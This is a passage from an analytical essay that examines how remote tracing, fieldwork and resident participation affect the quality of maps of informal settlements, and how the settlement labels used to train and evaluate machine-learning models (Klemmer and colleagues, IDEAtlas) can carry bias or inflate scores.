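| Korail, Dhaka | 22,407 | Experienced OpenStreetMap volunteers | 0% | 100% |

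Earlier volunteers had already mapped part of Sasa, so its score rose from about 18% to 84% before fieldwork began.

Density explains part of the pattern. Sasa, a resettled community with a clear layout, did best, while Korail's buildings were so close together that volunteers struggled to separate them. But Viwandani is about seven times as dense as Sasa and gained almost as much from remote tracing. Azam Basti is only half as dense as the Nairobi settlements and gained nothing. Its roofs were mostly concrete with smaller structures on top, and volunteers could not tell where one building ended. Yeboah and colleagues call the link with density only indicative because they studied just seven settlements.

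### Too many buildings, too few paths

The number of buildings on the map at each stage gives a better idea of which kinds of mistake the volunteers made, which the completeness scores do not show. The table below combines Porto de Albuquerque and colleagues' counts from before and after remote tracing with Yeboah and colleagues' counts after fieldwork. It leaves out Korail because the earlier paper's count for it already included fieldwork.

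| Settlement | Before the project | After remote tracing | After fieldwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sasa | 1,842 | 2,063 | 2,047 |
| Bariga | 0 | 2,352 | 911 |
| Idikan | 2 | 2,639 | 1,882 |
| Azam Basti | 0 | 3,126 | 2,566 |
| Viwandani | 1,415 | 7,759 | 7,470 |
| Korogocho | 6,405 | 10,229 | 6,444 |

In all six settlements, the map had fewer buildings after fieldwork than before. The total fell by 24%, from 28,168 to 21,320. Bariga's drop is so large that a boundary change may explain part of it, but the counts also fell substantially in Korogocho (37%), Idikan (29%) and Azam Basti (18%).

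The most likely reason is that volunteers drew single buildings as several. If fieldworkers then merged these outlines, the final map would have fewer and larger buildings, and the outlines left unedited would tend to be small. Korogocho fits this pattern. Unedited outlines made up 32% of its buildings after fieldwork but only 15% of its building area. In Bariga, the figures were 55% and 30%. In Viwandani, where the count hardly changed, both were 64%. Korogocho's structures mostly stand in rows, and a row of rooms under patched metal sheets could easily look like several buildings from above.

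Overall, the remote volunteers drew too many buildings, although remote tracers are usually expected to miss homes in crowded places. They may also have missed some homes, since drawing buildings that do not exist can hide those omissions in the total. The net error was 1% in Sasa and 59% in Korogocho, and this unevenness makes it labelling bias. A model trained on the uncorrected outlines would probably learn to split up long roofs in Korogocho.

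Adding buildings to a map does not necessarily improve it. Korogocho gained 3,824 structures during remote tracing, but after fieldwork its total was only 39 higher than before the project. Porto de Albuquerque and colleagues, writing before most of the fieldwork, had presented the rise in mapped structures as an improvement in completeness.

Remote tracing, by contrast, missed many routes (roads and footpaths). Korogocho had about three and a half times as many mapped routes after fieldwork as before it, and Azam Basti more than twice as many. Remote tracing added less than 10% to the completeness of routes in four of the seven settlements. Yeboah and colleagues nevertheless describe routes as easy to interpret and advise teams always to trace them remotely, because fieldworkers need them to find their way. Where buildings are hard to make out, they recommend tracing only routes and well-known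 landmarks, such as mosques and police stations, and leaving individual buildings to fieldwork.

The 2019 slides go further and suggest that less dense areas don't need fieldwork. This seems reasonable for drawing a survey sample in a place like Sasa, where fieldwork changed the count by only 1%. But it is unclear how dense an area can be before it needs fieldwork. Idikan is less than half as dense as either Nairobi settlement, yet fieldwork reduced its count by 29%, compared with 4% in Viwandani.

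### Edits that are not errors

Remote tracing may still have been useful in Karachi and Dhaka despite its score of 0% there. Yeboah and colleagues acknowledge that the score could mean either that none of the traced buildings survived or that all of them needed correction. In Azam Basti, the volunteers' total was 22% above the final one, so they had found most of the built-up area even if their outlines were poor.

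The formula counts any edit as a failure, so moving one corner by half a metre lowers the score as much as deleting a building from the map that never existed. Changes to a building's description may count too. If they do, a fieldworker who added the same detail to every building in a settlement could reduce its score to zero. OpenStreetMap's history distinguishes new buildings, deletions, changes of shape and changes of description, and the 2019 slides chart these separately for Azam Basti, Sasa and Korogocho. The team could therefore have calculated a score that ignored minor edits.

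Some edits also reflect real changes on the ground. In Korail, where people regularly demolish and rebuild homes, tracing began in December 2017 and fieldwork ended in February 2019. If an owner rebuilt a house after a volunteer had traced it but before the fieldworkers arrived, a correct outline would be scored as an error. Azam Basti's residents were also adding storeys during this period.

The score can also be too high, because it treats every unedited outline as correct, even if nobody checked it. If fieldworkers skipped a lane because it was flooded or they felt unsafe, or checked it carelessly, any mistakes they missed in the remote tracing would count as correct outlines.

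The final fieldwork map is the reference, so it scores 100% whatever its quality. According to the project's protocol, no gold standard exists for checking its methods in these settlements. A second team could partially test the map by remapping a random sample of blocks without seeing the first team's results. If the two teams agreed closely, the map would be a much stronger reference.

Despite these problems, there is good evidence that fieldwork matters. Correcting for trivial edits might raise the scores in Karachi and Dhaka, but it would not explain why the number of buildings in Korogocho fell by more than a third. The scores are weaker evidence of how much of the original tracing was wrong.

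### Who did the mapping

The project's results cannot show whether residents map better than outsiders, because each settlement had different mappers. Experienced volunteers scored 0% in Dhaka and trained residents scored 64% in Viwandani, but the Dhaka settlement was the most crowded. A fair comparison would need residents, students and experienced volunteers to trace the same blocks.

The Nairobi results show that local knowledge has limits when people work from satellite images, since a resident may know a lane well and still not recognise its roofs from above. Residents traced most of both settlements, but fieldworkers still had to add or change 36% of Viwandani's buildings and 68% of Korogocho's. Yeboah and colleagues conclude that even local mapping teams cannot reach full quality remotely.

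Describing the mappers as "trained residents" is also a simplification. Porto de Albuquerque and colleagues list 61 participants for Viwandani, made up of 35 residents, 13 project team members, and 13 OpenStreetMap volunteers from Kenya and elsewhere. They do not say how many buildings each group traced, and in volunteer mapping a few experienced people often do a large share of the work.

Yeboah and colleagues also report completeness per mapper, which makes the students in Sasa look much more productive than the residents of Viwandani (6.0% each against 1.3%). The gap comes mostly from the difference in task size. The 11 active mappers in Sasa added about 123 buildings each that remained unedited, and the 49 in Viwandani added about 98 each. The team's view that newly trained mappers can produce high-quality data is therefore plausible. Porto de Albuquerque and colleagues similarly report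 that trained students in Nigeria achieved results comparable to those of Dhaka's experienced volunteers, though a little more slowly. But they wrote this before the fieldwork in Nigeria, and the later figures for Bariga and Idikan make their claim less convincing.

### Being on site and being a resident

Fieldwork improves a map partly because someone visits the place and partly because of what that person already knows. These two effects are easy to confuse when residents do the fieldwork, as in Viwandani, where all the data collectors came from the settlement.

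Any careful visitor can see a wall hidden under a shared roof, a covered passage or a staircase to a second home, and can find out whether a building is a shop or a house by looking or asking. Most of the corrections to building outlines in the seven settlements were probably ones that such a visitor could have made. The Nigerian results are consistent with this, since postgraduate students did most of the mapping there.

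A project in Mumbai shows more clearly what local people add. Kaula Bandar is a settlement of about 14,000 people on a former shipping pier. Thomson, Shitole and colleagues (2014), in *A System for Household Enumeration and Re-identification in Densely Populated Slums*, explain that neither satellite images nor GPS could locate homes there. In the images, the rooftops looked like one continuous surface. On the ground, buildings covered most of the lanes and blocked the GPS signal. Even in the open, the GPS error could reach 10 metres, while homes measured two to eight square metres.

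Three field researchers, two of them from nearby communities, devised a code for homes that also works as walking directions. K9-LSL2-LBL1-R3D means the ninth main lane in one researcher's section, the second sub-lane on the left, the first by-lane on the left, and the third house on the right, downstairs. U marks an upstairs home, usually occupied by tenants. In 2012, ten people coded the whole settlement in less than four days.

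The codes let young local researchers, who had little training in the system, find any home within minutes. During a health survey, they returned about 96% of residents' health cards within a week. In other settlements, team members had needed 20 to 30 minutes to find each household with a GPS receiver and a printed map. The speed came from the coding system as well as from local knowledge, and an outsider with the same list of codes could probably have found the homes too.

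Local people contributed more to gaining access. According to the team, residents agreed to take part largely because young people from the settlement collected the data. Many had been reluctant to sign or give a thumbprint, which they associated with the government and the police, so the researchers switched to verbal consent. Without such adjustments, a survey could miss the households that most fear officials, and drawing walls accurately would not correct for that.

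Residents also know the recent past. Large fires in Kaula Bandar destroyed about 9% of homes in 2010 and 3% in 2013, and in most cases the same tenants rebuilt and moved back in. A visitor who saw the new buildings might assume that new people lived there. In the seven settlements, the three-month rule for absent households relied on the same kind of knowledge, because only neighbours could say when they had last seen someone.

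However, fieldworkers can often get this knowledge by asking. Under the three-month rule, a student could ask the neighbours and write down the answer. This weakens the case for resident mappers if the aim is only accurate labels, because residents could contribute as informants instead. But the fieldworker would then decide whom to ask and what to record. The labels would also depend on honest answers, and the project's protocol cites evidence that people may misrepresent themselves if they think it will benefit their community.

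Resident mappers do not guarantee cooperation either. In the health survey that followed the mapping, Viwandani had the lowest response rate of the seven settlements, at 57%, and Korail had the highest, at 94%. Viwandani is home mainly to economic migrants and borders an industrial area, so many people may have been at work. Still, the figures don't show that using local data collectors for the mapping made people there more willing to answer questions later.

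A better argument for resident mappers is that they stay in the settlement and could update its maps. According to the protocol, maps of these settlements can go out of date quickly and will stay accurate only if residents have the training and tools to update them. Researchers in Kaula Bandar coded the settlement in 2010 and again in 2012, after residents had built new lanes. Yeboah and colleagues' data on the seven settlements stop at the end of fieldwork, so they do not show whether residents kept the maps up to date.

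### Blantyre: a "participatory" map by researchers and students

Some projects are called "participatory" although residents do none of the mapping. *Updated fine-scale location data for Blantyre district collected using a low-cost approach* (Baluwa, Kalonde and colleagues, 2025) describes one in southern Malawi, where a cholera outbreak lasted from March 2022 to August 2023. Health records listed a patient's address as the name of a residential area, and health workers often had no map showing where that area was.

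The team trained five data collectors in a single day. Two were research assistants at a medical research programme, and three were students from different universities, recruited through a WhatsApp group for Malawi's OpenStreetMap community. They used a phone form to record one GPS point for each residential area, usually at a landmark such as a market, a water point or a chief's house, and did not map individual buildings.

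Local knowledge came from health surveillance assistants, government health workers who live in the areas they serve. They guided the data collectors to each place and helped sort out different spellings of its name. The team also consulted village heads in the west of the district, but its five meetings to encourage participation were with district health officials and research programme staff.

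This arrangement suited the task because a health worker who visits homes every day may know a whole area better than any single resident, and the team needed results during an epidemic. In 15 working days, the five collectors located 764 of the 1,285 places on their list, or 59.5%. But residents did not choose which places to include. The list came from cholera and malaria records and the government's official place names, and Baluwa and colleagues point out that it probably under-represents communities with little access to health care.

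The team reports a total cost of $2,006, or about $2.60 per place, and compares it with $15–25 for professional surveyors, a figure from informal conversations. The team's total covers only lunches, transport and phone credit, not the wages of the research assistants, the health workers and the staff who processed the data. The stated accuracy of under five metres applies to the landmark, so it is of little use for judging the extent of the area around it.

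Baluwa and colleagues also report better coverage in rural areas (64.4%) than in urban ones (35.6%). These percentages are shares of the 764 places the team located, so they do not measure coverage. If, for example, 70% of the places on the original list were rural, the team would have found about 55% of the rural places and 71% of the urban ones.

The team could not locate 521 places, most of them from the cholera records, often because a clerk had written down a house name or an informal description. A neighbour of the patient could probably have identified many of these places.

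## Ibadan and Lagos: a model trained on community-mapped buildings

In 2020, Klemmer and colleagues used the maps of the three Nigerian settlements (Sasa and Idikan in Ibadan, and Bariga in Lagos) to train neural networks to recognise residential land in satellite images. They were working towards a gridded population map, with a cell size that users could choose, to help governments and NGOs allocate resources, for instance in a medical emergency. Two of the four authors, Godwin Yeboah and João Porto de Albuquerque, had also worked on the mapping.

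Their preprint makes the most direct case that labels produced with residents keep bias out of a model. But its experiment measures how well a network trained in Ibadan works in Lagos, not whether such labels keep bias out.

### What makes ground truth equitable

Klemmer and colleagues set four conditions for what they call equitable ground truth. Researchers must work with local partners, trained residents must help make the labels, someone must check them a second time, and the team must release the data openly.

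Local partners and residents supply knowledge that a remote tracer lacks, and the second check catches mistakes. Open release lets outsiders look for errors and residents use the map, but it doesn't by itself make the labels more accurate.

Klemmer and colleagues argue that if people who know a place make and check its labels, errors from ignorance or carelessness never reach the model. They write that this practice lets them "avoid carrying forward potential biases into the modeling pipeline", and they see it as removing root causes of bias. Other methods for making models fairer leave the labels alone and adjust the training or the model's output.

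The fieldwork in the seven settlements showed that remote tracing can go badly wrong, and unevenly, so a more careful process should remove some labelling bias. But it doesn't address bias from the choice of settlements or from what researchers do with the labels afterwards. According to Porto de Albuquerque and colleagues, the project picked its settlements based on existing relationships with the communities, so a settlement without links to a partner institution was unlikely to enter the data.

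The Nigerian labels also fit the definition only loosely, because postgraduate students did most of the mapping there.

### How the experiment worked

The team divided the land into tiles of 36 by 36 metres. They labelled a tile "residential" if homes covered at least 30% of it, and "non-residential" otherwise. They trained the networks on 1,056 tiles from the two Ibadan settlements and validated them on 646 tiles from Lagos.

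The 1,056 training tiles cover only about 1.4 square kilometres, roughly the area of 15 of the 99,902 images that Google's annotators labelled for Open Buildings. Klemmer and colleagues explain that their labelling method takes a lot of resources, which limited how many labels they could make.

To make up for the shortage, they used transfer learning, in which a network first learns from a large collection of other images and then adapts to the new task. They tried ResNet50, which has about 25 million weights, and MobileNetV2, a much smaller network designed for phones. Developers usually pretrain both on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million everyday photographs. The early layers of such a network respond to edges and textures, which are useful in almost any image, but the later layers respond to things like animals and vehicles seen from the ground, which are much less useful for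 rooftops seen from above. Resolution may also be a problem, because a tile at 50 centimetres per pixel is only 72 pixels wide, while these networks usually train on images 224 pixels wide.

Accuracy was 75% on the training tiles and 63% on the Lagos tiles.

### The missing baseline

The network's 63% accuracy in Lagos was lower than a program would get by ignoring the image and always answering "non-residential." About two thirds of the tiles were non-residential, so that program would be right about 67% of the time. On 646 tiles, that means about 431 correct answers, compared with the network's 407.

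The exact baseline depends on the mix of tiles in Lagos. If a share *q* of them is non-residential, the better of the two constant answers has an accuracy of *q* or 1 − *q*, whichever is larger. The network would beat it only if *q* were between 37% and 63%. With 646 tiles, sampling error alone gives the network's score a margin of error of almost four points either way, and the real margin is wider because neighbouring tiles resemble each other. The network may therefore have been slightly better or slightly worse than the constant answer, and the result is not good evidence that it was better.

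A network whose accuracy is below the baseline may still have learned something. The table compares the constant answer with two hypothetical networks that both score 63%, assuming that 215 of the Lagos tiles are residential.

| Method | Residential tiles found (of 215) | Non-residential tiles recognised (of 431) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "non-residential" | 0 | 431 | 67% |
| Invented network A | 43 | 364 | 63% |
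| Invented network B | 129 | 278 | 63% |

Network A labels 20% of the residential tiles and 16% of the others as residential, which is hardly better than guessing. Network B labels 60% and 35% as residential, so it has learned something about what housing looks like. An aid agency looking for homes would prefer network B to a model that gives every tile the same label, even though B makes more mistakes overall. Precision and recall could distinguish A from B, but accuracy alone can't.

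The training score of 75% is low too. If two thirds of the Ibadan tiles were also non-residential, it is eight points above what the network would score by always answering "non-residential". A network the size of ResNet50 can memorise a thousand images, even with random labels, if training can change all its weights. The team therefore seems to have kept most of the weights fixed or stopped training early. Both are reasonable precautions with so few labels, but they mean the experiment probably shows more about small datasets than about whether it matters who made the labels.

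### From a building map to a tile label

The researchers trained the networks on tile labels they had calculated from the community's map, and this step discarded much of what the fieldwork had added.

In Idikan, fieldwork reduced the number of mapped buildings by 29%, probably by merging outlines where volunteers had drawn several over one building. These merges would rarely change a tile's label, because the label depends only on the share of ground that homes cover, and several outlines over one house cover about the same ground as one correct outline. The label also ignores the list of households in each building. It mainly keeps the fieldwork's record of which buildings are homes. That record mattered most for training the network, but Yeboah and colleagues leave checking the accuracy of such descriptions to future work.

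That record may also be hard to learn from images. *A contextual exploration of healthcare service use in urban slums in Nigeria* reports that the resettled community on the edge of Ibadan surrounds a major food market, and that the old central settlement contains three major markets where many residents trade. Where shops and homes have similar roofs, the network can't tell them apart in the images, so its score will be low even if the labels are correct. Labelling tiles only as built-up or empty would probably have produced a higher score but a less useful map, with market halls counted as housing. The 63% score is therefore weak evidence either for or against the labels.

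### How the 30% rule could bring bias back

The threshold is a bigger problem for the claim about bias. The researchers applied it after the mapping was finished, and it affects spacious and crowded settlements differently.

Sasa has 1,706 buildings per square kilometre, or about 2.2 per tile. Even if all were homes, they would have to cover an average of 176 square metres each for a typical tile to count as residential. That is large for buildings that house an average of 2.8 people. Idikan has about 6.1 buildings per tile, so 64 square metres each would be enough. A typical occupied tile is therefore more likely to be labelled "non-residential" in Sasa than in Idikan. Sasa is also about three times as large, so it probably supplied most of the training tiles.

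A tile with six detached houses of 60 square metres each is labelled "non-residential" because the houses cover 360 square metres, or 28% of the tile, although about 17 people would live there at Sasa's average. A tile with a single 400-square-metre apartment block (31%) is labelled "residential". The label also depends on where the grid lines fall. A compact group of homes covering 500 square metres makes a tile residential if the whole group lies inside that tile. If the group is split evenly among four tiles, each contains 125 square metres of housing, or about 10%, and all four are labelled non-residential.

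People live in many of the tiles that the rule probably excludes. Sasa has about 5,800 residents, or about six per tile across the whole settlement. Many of them are migrants from northern Nigeria, whereas Idikan is an old quarter whose residents are mostly from the area. If a population map treated non-residential tiles as empty, it would probably leave out a larger share of people in Sasa than in Idikan. This would be labelling bias even if every outline and description on the community's map were correct.

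A yes-or-no label needs some cut-off, and 30% is defensible for finding dense housing. But the right value depends on the purpose of the map, and here the purpose had changed. The maps originally served a health survey, and *A protocol for a multi-site, spatially-referenced household survey in slum settings* stresses that the survey's list of households should be complete. For that purpose, an isolated house counts as much as one in a crowded lane, but the 30% rule usually leaves it out.

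*Position* (2026), a paper about how machine-learning researchers construct ground truth, argues that everyone involved needs a shared understanding of what they are labelling, why, and how to turn the idea into categories. It also urges researchers to review critically what labels can convey before using them. In Nigeria, following this advice could have meant asking the local partners and residents what should count as a residential tile, and they could have pointed out that a rule suited to Idikan would miss many homes in Sasa.

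A project in Montreal shows how much such decisions can matter even when community members make the labels themselves. For *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026), twelve people from seven community organisations annotated 100 street scenes, half photographs and half synthetic images. To compare AI models' descriptions of the scenes with the participants' answers, the researchers had to translate the French responses into a common set of English labels, combine twelve opinions into one, and decide how to treat missing answers.

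Suppose five of the twelve answer "yes", three answer "no" and four abstain. If the researchers drop the abstentions, "yes" has a 63% majority, and a model that answers "yes" is correct. If they count abstaining as an answer, "yes" has only 42%, so there is no majority answer to compare the model's answer with. The Montreal team made both rules available so that others could check how much the choice affects the scores, and it does not treat the consensus as a hidden truth. Klemmer and colleagues could have published results for several thresholds, such as 10%, 20% and 30%, to show how much their findings depended on the cut-off.

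### The Lagos tiles

Testing the networks in another city was a good decision because it avoids the overlap between training and test neighbourhoods that weakens the SLUM-i benchmark. An agency that wants to map a new settlement needs to know how a model performs in places it wasn't trained on.

However, Bariga covers about 0.33 square kilometres, which leaves room for only about 255 separate tiles of this size. The 646 Lagos tiles would cover 0.84 square kilometres, about two and a half times the settlement's area, and Klemmer and colleagues do not explain the difference. The tiles may overlap, in which case there are fewer than 646 independent tests and the margin of error is larger.

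Alternatively, the tiles may extend beyond the settlement's boundary. The building counts are consistent with this, since volunteers had traced 2,352 buildings for Bariga, about 2.6 times the 911 on the map after fieldwork. If the volunteers traced a wider area than the fieldworkers checked, and the tiles cover that wider area, about 60% of the validation tiles lie where nobody checked the labels on foot. If the team used only the fieldworkers' final set of homes, any homes in those tiles would count as empty ground. The similar ratios could be a coincidence, but if they aren't, the validation score partly measures agreement with labels that don't meet the paper's own standard.

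The 12-point drop between the training and validation scores also has several possible causes. The networks may have fitted the details of particular Ibadan tiles, Lagos may look different, or the proportion of residential tiles may differ between the two sets. A third group of tiles, from Ibadan but kept out of training, would have helped separate the first cause from the others.

Models are hard to transfer between places, even within one city. In the Nairobi pilot where slum residents helped researchers count people, separate models for the major slums, apart from Kibera, explained close to 90% of the variation in population between grid cells. A single model for all the slums explained only 20% to 25%, although a version that allowed for location did better. If settlements a few kilometres apart need different models, the drop between Ibadan and Lagos is unsurprising.

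Converting tile labels into numbers of people would also be difficult. Using the project's averages, a typical tile has about 6 residents in Sasa and about 35 in Bariga. A map that gave every residential tile Sasa's average population would therefore greatly undercount Bariga, even if it classified every tile correctly. The best check would be to compare the map's estimates with counts of people, as *Evaluating the Accuracy of Gridded Population Estimates in Slums* did for population grids, using residents' Know Your City counts. The health project's household lists could have supported a similar check in all three Nigerian settlements.

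### Why the result can't support the claim about bias

Showing that equitable ground truth keeps bias out of a model requires comparing it with a second model trained on labels made in another way. Klemmer and colleagues trained on one set of labels, so their result would not reveal the effect of those labels even if the accuracy had been 95%. A comparison was possible, since OpenStreetMap's edit history preserves the building outlines as they were before fieldwork.

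Another reason a very high score would have been ambiguous is that the validation labels came from the same mapping project as the training labels and followed the same 30% rule. A network that learned to ignore scattered homes in Ibadan would be scored as correct for ignoring them in Lagos.

The experiment also doesn't measure bias, because the paper gives no error rates for different groups or types of building. An overall figure can hide large differences. If network B in the table found 80% of the more crowded half of the residential tiles and 40% of the more spacious half, it would still find 129 of 215 and have an accuracy of 63%, but it would miss tiles in the spacious half three times as often as those in the crowded half.

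Researchers could use the project's maps to look for such differences, comparing tiles by building density, home size or distance from the markets. In Sasa, they could also compare the areas where Yoruba residents and Hausa migrants live, if residents agreed to have those areas mapped. But the validation set included only one settlement, so they could not have told whether the networks worked better in some settlements than in others.

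### The authors' caveats and their ethical case

Klemmer and colleagues don't present their networks as a success. They write that the training data are limited because of the effort needed to make them, and that the findings show how difficult it is to transfer common benchmark models to real-world tasks. Both explanations are plausible. The approach also involves a trade-off, because a team with a fixed budget can afford fewer careful labels than rough ones. If the shortage makes the model worse everywhere, residents could end up with a less useful map, even if it is less biased.

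They argue on ethical grounds that people in informal settlements should contribute their own knowledge to data about them and keep agency over the results. This argument belongs to a wider effort to make machine learning more inclusive, fair and accountable, and it doesn't depend on the accuracy figure. If residents have a right to take part, they have it whether a network scores 63% or 93%, and a model made entirely at a desk would not satisfy that right even if it scored 93%.

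This case depends on how the project treated residents, and the evidence on that is mixed. According to Porto de Albuquerque and colleagues, residents who took part in the fieldwork could also map other community concerns, which goes further than correcting outlines drawn by others. The organisers also hoped the maps would help communities gain political recognition and a place in city planning. But Yeboah and colleagues leave for future work how mappers, particularly residents, perceive the process, so the organisers' account of participation lacks residents' own views.

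Open release can also conflict with residents' agency. Residents can use and edit the outlines on OpenStreetMap without asking a university, but anyone else can copy them. A resident who later regrets the release can change the live map but can't recall the copies. The health survey's responses were encrypted, and only authorised users could download them. This protected respondents but left the researchers to decide who got access.

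### Later work

No published study appears to have retested the claim by training the same model once on equitable labels and once on ordinary ones. Seven months after the preprint, Yeboah and colleagues listed combining participatory mapping with machine learning to detect buildings and estimate population as an emerging area of research.

The closest related evidence is about local labels in general. Neal, Seth and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Sustainable Census Independent Population Estimation in Mozambique*, estimated the population of two districts using a microcensus, a full count of people in small sample areas. They predicted building footprints using existing annotated datasets and added "dot" annotations from the two districts, which are quicker to make than outlines. Building area estimated this way gave better population predictions than publicly available data alone. This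 supports collecting some labels in the area a model will map. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the dots from that of the model trained on existing datasets, and it doesn't test whether residents would place the dots more accurately than outsiders.

The Open Cities AI Challenge, a competition to improve models that detect buildings, used locally produced training data from African cities. Its organisers still treated bias as an open question. According to OpenDRI's *When community mapping meets artificial intelligence*, they ran a separate track in which participants examined bias in data collection and in the use of machine learning for mapping. OpenDRI, a World Bank programme for open data on disaster risk, concluded that the competition had helped show how bias and error in AI can misrepresent marginalised communities.

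## Eight cities: correcting the labels and retraining the model

Klemmer and colleagues trained on a single set of labels, so they could not measure how much better labels improve a model. IDEAtlas, a project funded by the European Space Agency, comes closer to measuring this. Its researchers trained a network on existing settlement maps from eight cities, asked local people to correct the maps, and retrained the network on the corrected versions. The scores rose, but the researchers probably changed the test labels along with the training labels, which makes the rise hard to interpret.

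The University of Twente in the Netherlands leads the project, with the Austrian company GeoVille as its partner. According to the university's *IDEAtlas*, the project is meant to help governments track a United Nations indicator, the share of city dwellers who live in slums, informal settlements or inadequate housing. The team calls these places deprived urban areas.

### The network and its images

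The network uses free images from two European satellite systems: Sentinel-2, which takes optical images, and Sentinel-1, which uses radar and so also works through cloud. A third input is a map of building density. The network processes the different inputs in separate branches, merges them, and gives every pixel one of three classes: deprived, other built-up, or not built-up. The design builds on U-Net, a type of network that shrinks an image to summarise each pixel's surroundings and then enlarges the result to full size.

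Each output pixel covers 10 by 10 metres. In Korogocho, an area that size holds more than one building on average, so the network can't pick out individual homes and has to rely on the texture of a neighbourhood. The network has only about 33,000 weights, compared with roughly 25 million in ResNet50, which makes it less able to memorise its training data and helps when labels are scarce.

In *User and data-centric artificial intelligence for mapping urban deprivation in multiple cities*, Tareke, Silva Filho and colleagues (2024) found that Sentinel-2 images combined with measurements of building form gave the most accurate maps. Correcting the settlement labels does not fix errors in the building data, or any undercount in the population density data that the team combines with the settlement map to estimate how many people live in the settlements.

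### How local users corrected the labels

Tareke, Silva Filho and colleagues describe the correction in *Innovative Data Solutions for Inclusive Cities*. They began with the reference data each city could supply, which typically left out settlements, contained inconsistencies or gave one value for a whole administrative unit, such as a census tract.

The last of these faults can seriously distort both evaluation and training. Suppose a 40-hectare tract contains a 10-hectare settlement, and the label marks the whole tract as deprived. A model that outlined the settlement perfectly would have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.25 and an F1 of only 0.40. Training on this label would also teach the network to classify the formal housing in the rest of the tract as deprived.

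The team trained the network on this first version and produced a draft map of each city. It then held workshops, in person and online, as part of its Living Labs, a continuing collaboration with the people expected to use the maps. Participants reviewed the draft, marked areas it had left out and judged whether its predictions were right. They could also work in an online portal, where users can inspect predictions, draw settlement boundaries, correct misclassified areas and leave comments, according to *User- and Data-Centric GeoAI for Scalable Mapping of Deprived Urban Areas* (Kuffer, Tareke and colleagues, 2026). The team added the corrections to the reference data and retrained the network on this second version.

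Users pointed out omitted settlements, especially smaller and newer ones, the kind of gap that Lahore's annotators were likely to copy from their registry.

However, some of the corrections needed no local knowledge. A researcher in Twente could replace a census tract with a settlement outline by looking at a sharper satellite image. Tareke and colleagues do not report how many corrections needed local knowledge, so the gain in scores can't be credited to it alone.

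Correcting a draft map is faster than drawing a new one, but it directs people's attention to the places the model has marked. A settlement missing from both the city's data and the draft will enter the second version only if someone in the workshop knows about it. Reviewers may also accept a plausible mistake that they would not have drawn themselves.

### Scores before and after

Across eight cities, the network's weighted average F1 ranged from 0.65 to 0.82. Tareke and colleagues report that the corrected labels raised scores in Mumbai, Medellín, Salvador and Mexico City, and improved them modestly in Jakarta and Lagos. Kuffer, Tareke and colleagues put the largest gain at 13%. They do not say whether this is relative, which would raise a score of 0.65 to 0.73, or in percentage points, which would raise it to 0.78.

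It is unclear which eight cities the range covers. The paper lists Lagos as a pilot city, but its list of cities with scores has Accra instead. Accra may be a mistake, since ESA (2025) and *IDEABench*, the dataset of labels that IDEAtlas released, also list Lagos among the pilot cities. If Accra is correct, the range may leave out Lagos, one of the two cities where the network struggled most.

A weighted average F1 can also hide how well the network maps settlements. Researchers usually calculate the F1 for each class and weight it by the number of pixels in that class. Suppose 5% of a city's pixels are deprived, 45% are other built-up land and 50% are not built-up, and the three F1 scores are 0.30, 0.75 and 0.85. The weighted average is 0.78, although the network does badly on the class that matters most. If better labels doubled the F1 for deprived areas to 0.60, the average would rise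 only to 0.79. The average could therefore rise modestly when the mapping of settlements has improved a lot, or rise clearly mostly because the network maps parks and formal housing better.

In the SLUM-i benchmark, adding more labels of the same kind did not help in Mumbai. The eight-city project and SLUM-i used different images and measures, but together their results suggest that label quality matters more than quantity in Mumbai.

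Tareke and colleagues attribute the modest gains in Jakarta and Lagos to complex urban forms and inconsistent reference data. Another round of correction should help if the labels are still inconsistent, but it won't help much if settlements there look like ordinary housing at 10 metres per pixel. The University of Twente gives some support to the urban-form explanation, since it claims an accuracy of around 80% only for cities where settlements have a distinct physical form. Tareke and colleagues conclude that local engagement must continue from both the modest gains and the large ones, so their conclusion depends little on the scores.

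### Why changing the test labels matters

Tareke and colleagues say they compared the network "using initial reference data (V1) and refined reference data (V2)". This seems to mean that they trained and tested each model on its own version of the labels, but they don't state this outright, and they don't mention using the same test set for both.

If the test labels did change, the score could rise without any improvement in the model. Suppose a city has 200 deprived cells of one hectare each, and the first labels include only 120 of them. The model marks 200 cells as deprived. Of these, 150 are deprived (90 that the labels include and 60 that they omit) and 50 are ordinary housing. The table shows how this model would score against different labels, without retraining.

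| Labels used for scoring | Cells labelled deprived | Model's detections that match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, with 80 omissions | 120 | 90 | 0.56 |
| Corrected version, with every deprived cell | 200 | 150 | 0.75 |
| Corrected version that also includes 30 of the model's mistakes | 230 | 180 | 0.84 |

Correcting the test labels raised the model's F1 from 0.56 to 0.75 without changing the model. The higher figure is its true score, which the first labels understated. If the team then retrains on the corrected labels, and the new model finds 170 of the 200 deprived cells with 40 false alarms, its F1 is 0.83. A paper that compared this with the original 0.56 would report a gain of 0.27, of which less than a third came from retraining.

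In the third row, the labels have become worse but the score has gone up. This can happen when reviewers start from the model's own map. If they accept 30 plausible mistakes as settlements, those mistakes enter the test labels, and the model's output is counted as correct when it repeats them. Local users reduce this problem because they are less likely than strangers to accept a mistake, but we can't tell by how much without an independent check.

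A fair comparison would score both models on the same labels. The original labels would do, but using them would mean counting every newly found settlement as an error, which could make the better model look worse. The corrected labels are a better choice as long as the test areas are separate from the training areas. A sample of neighbourhoods that surveyors had visited without seeing the draft map would be better still.

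The choice of test areas also matters. *IDEABench* contains 47,476 image patches of 128 by 128 pixels. At 10 metres per pixel, they would cover about 78,000 square kilometres if none overlapped, far more than the area of eight cities. Either many patches overlap or the total counts the same ground once for each layer of data. If they overlap, a random split into training and test sets would have the same weakness as SLUM-i's. Campomanes, Kuffer and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assessing the quality of spatial data*, reviewed 50 studies of deprived urban areas and found that many validated their models in ways that ignore the similarity of neighbouring places, which makes accuracy look too high.

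Correcting the labels should still have improved the network, because the experiments on label errors suggest reasons why training on fewer omissions would help. But the reported gains are weak evidence of how much it helped.

### Who the local users were

The project's "users" are mostly organisations. Tareke and colleagues list local and national governments, NGOs, community members, universities and private companies among the participants. The paper's co-authors, who were probably the closest partners, include staff of Argentina's settlement registry, Mexico's national statistics institute, a health research centre in Nairobi, an urban development institute in Jakarta, and universities or colleges in Mumbai, Salvador and Lagos. No co-author lists a residents' organisation as an affiliation.

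Residents took part and are thanked in the acknowledgements, along with community organisations. But the paper doesn't report how many took part, what share of the corrections they made or whose view prevailed when a resident and an official disagreed. Its results therefore apply to labels corrected by local people, broadly defined, and can't be used as evidence about residents' labels in particular.

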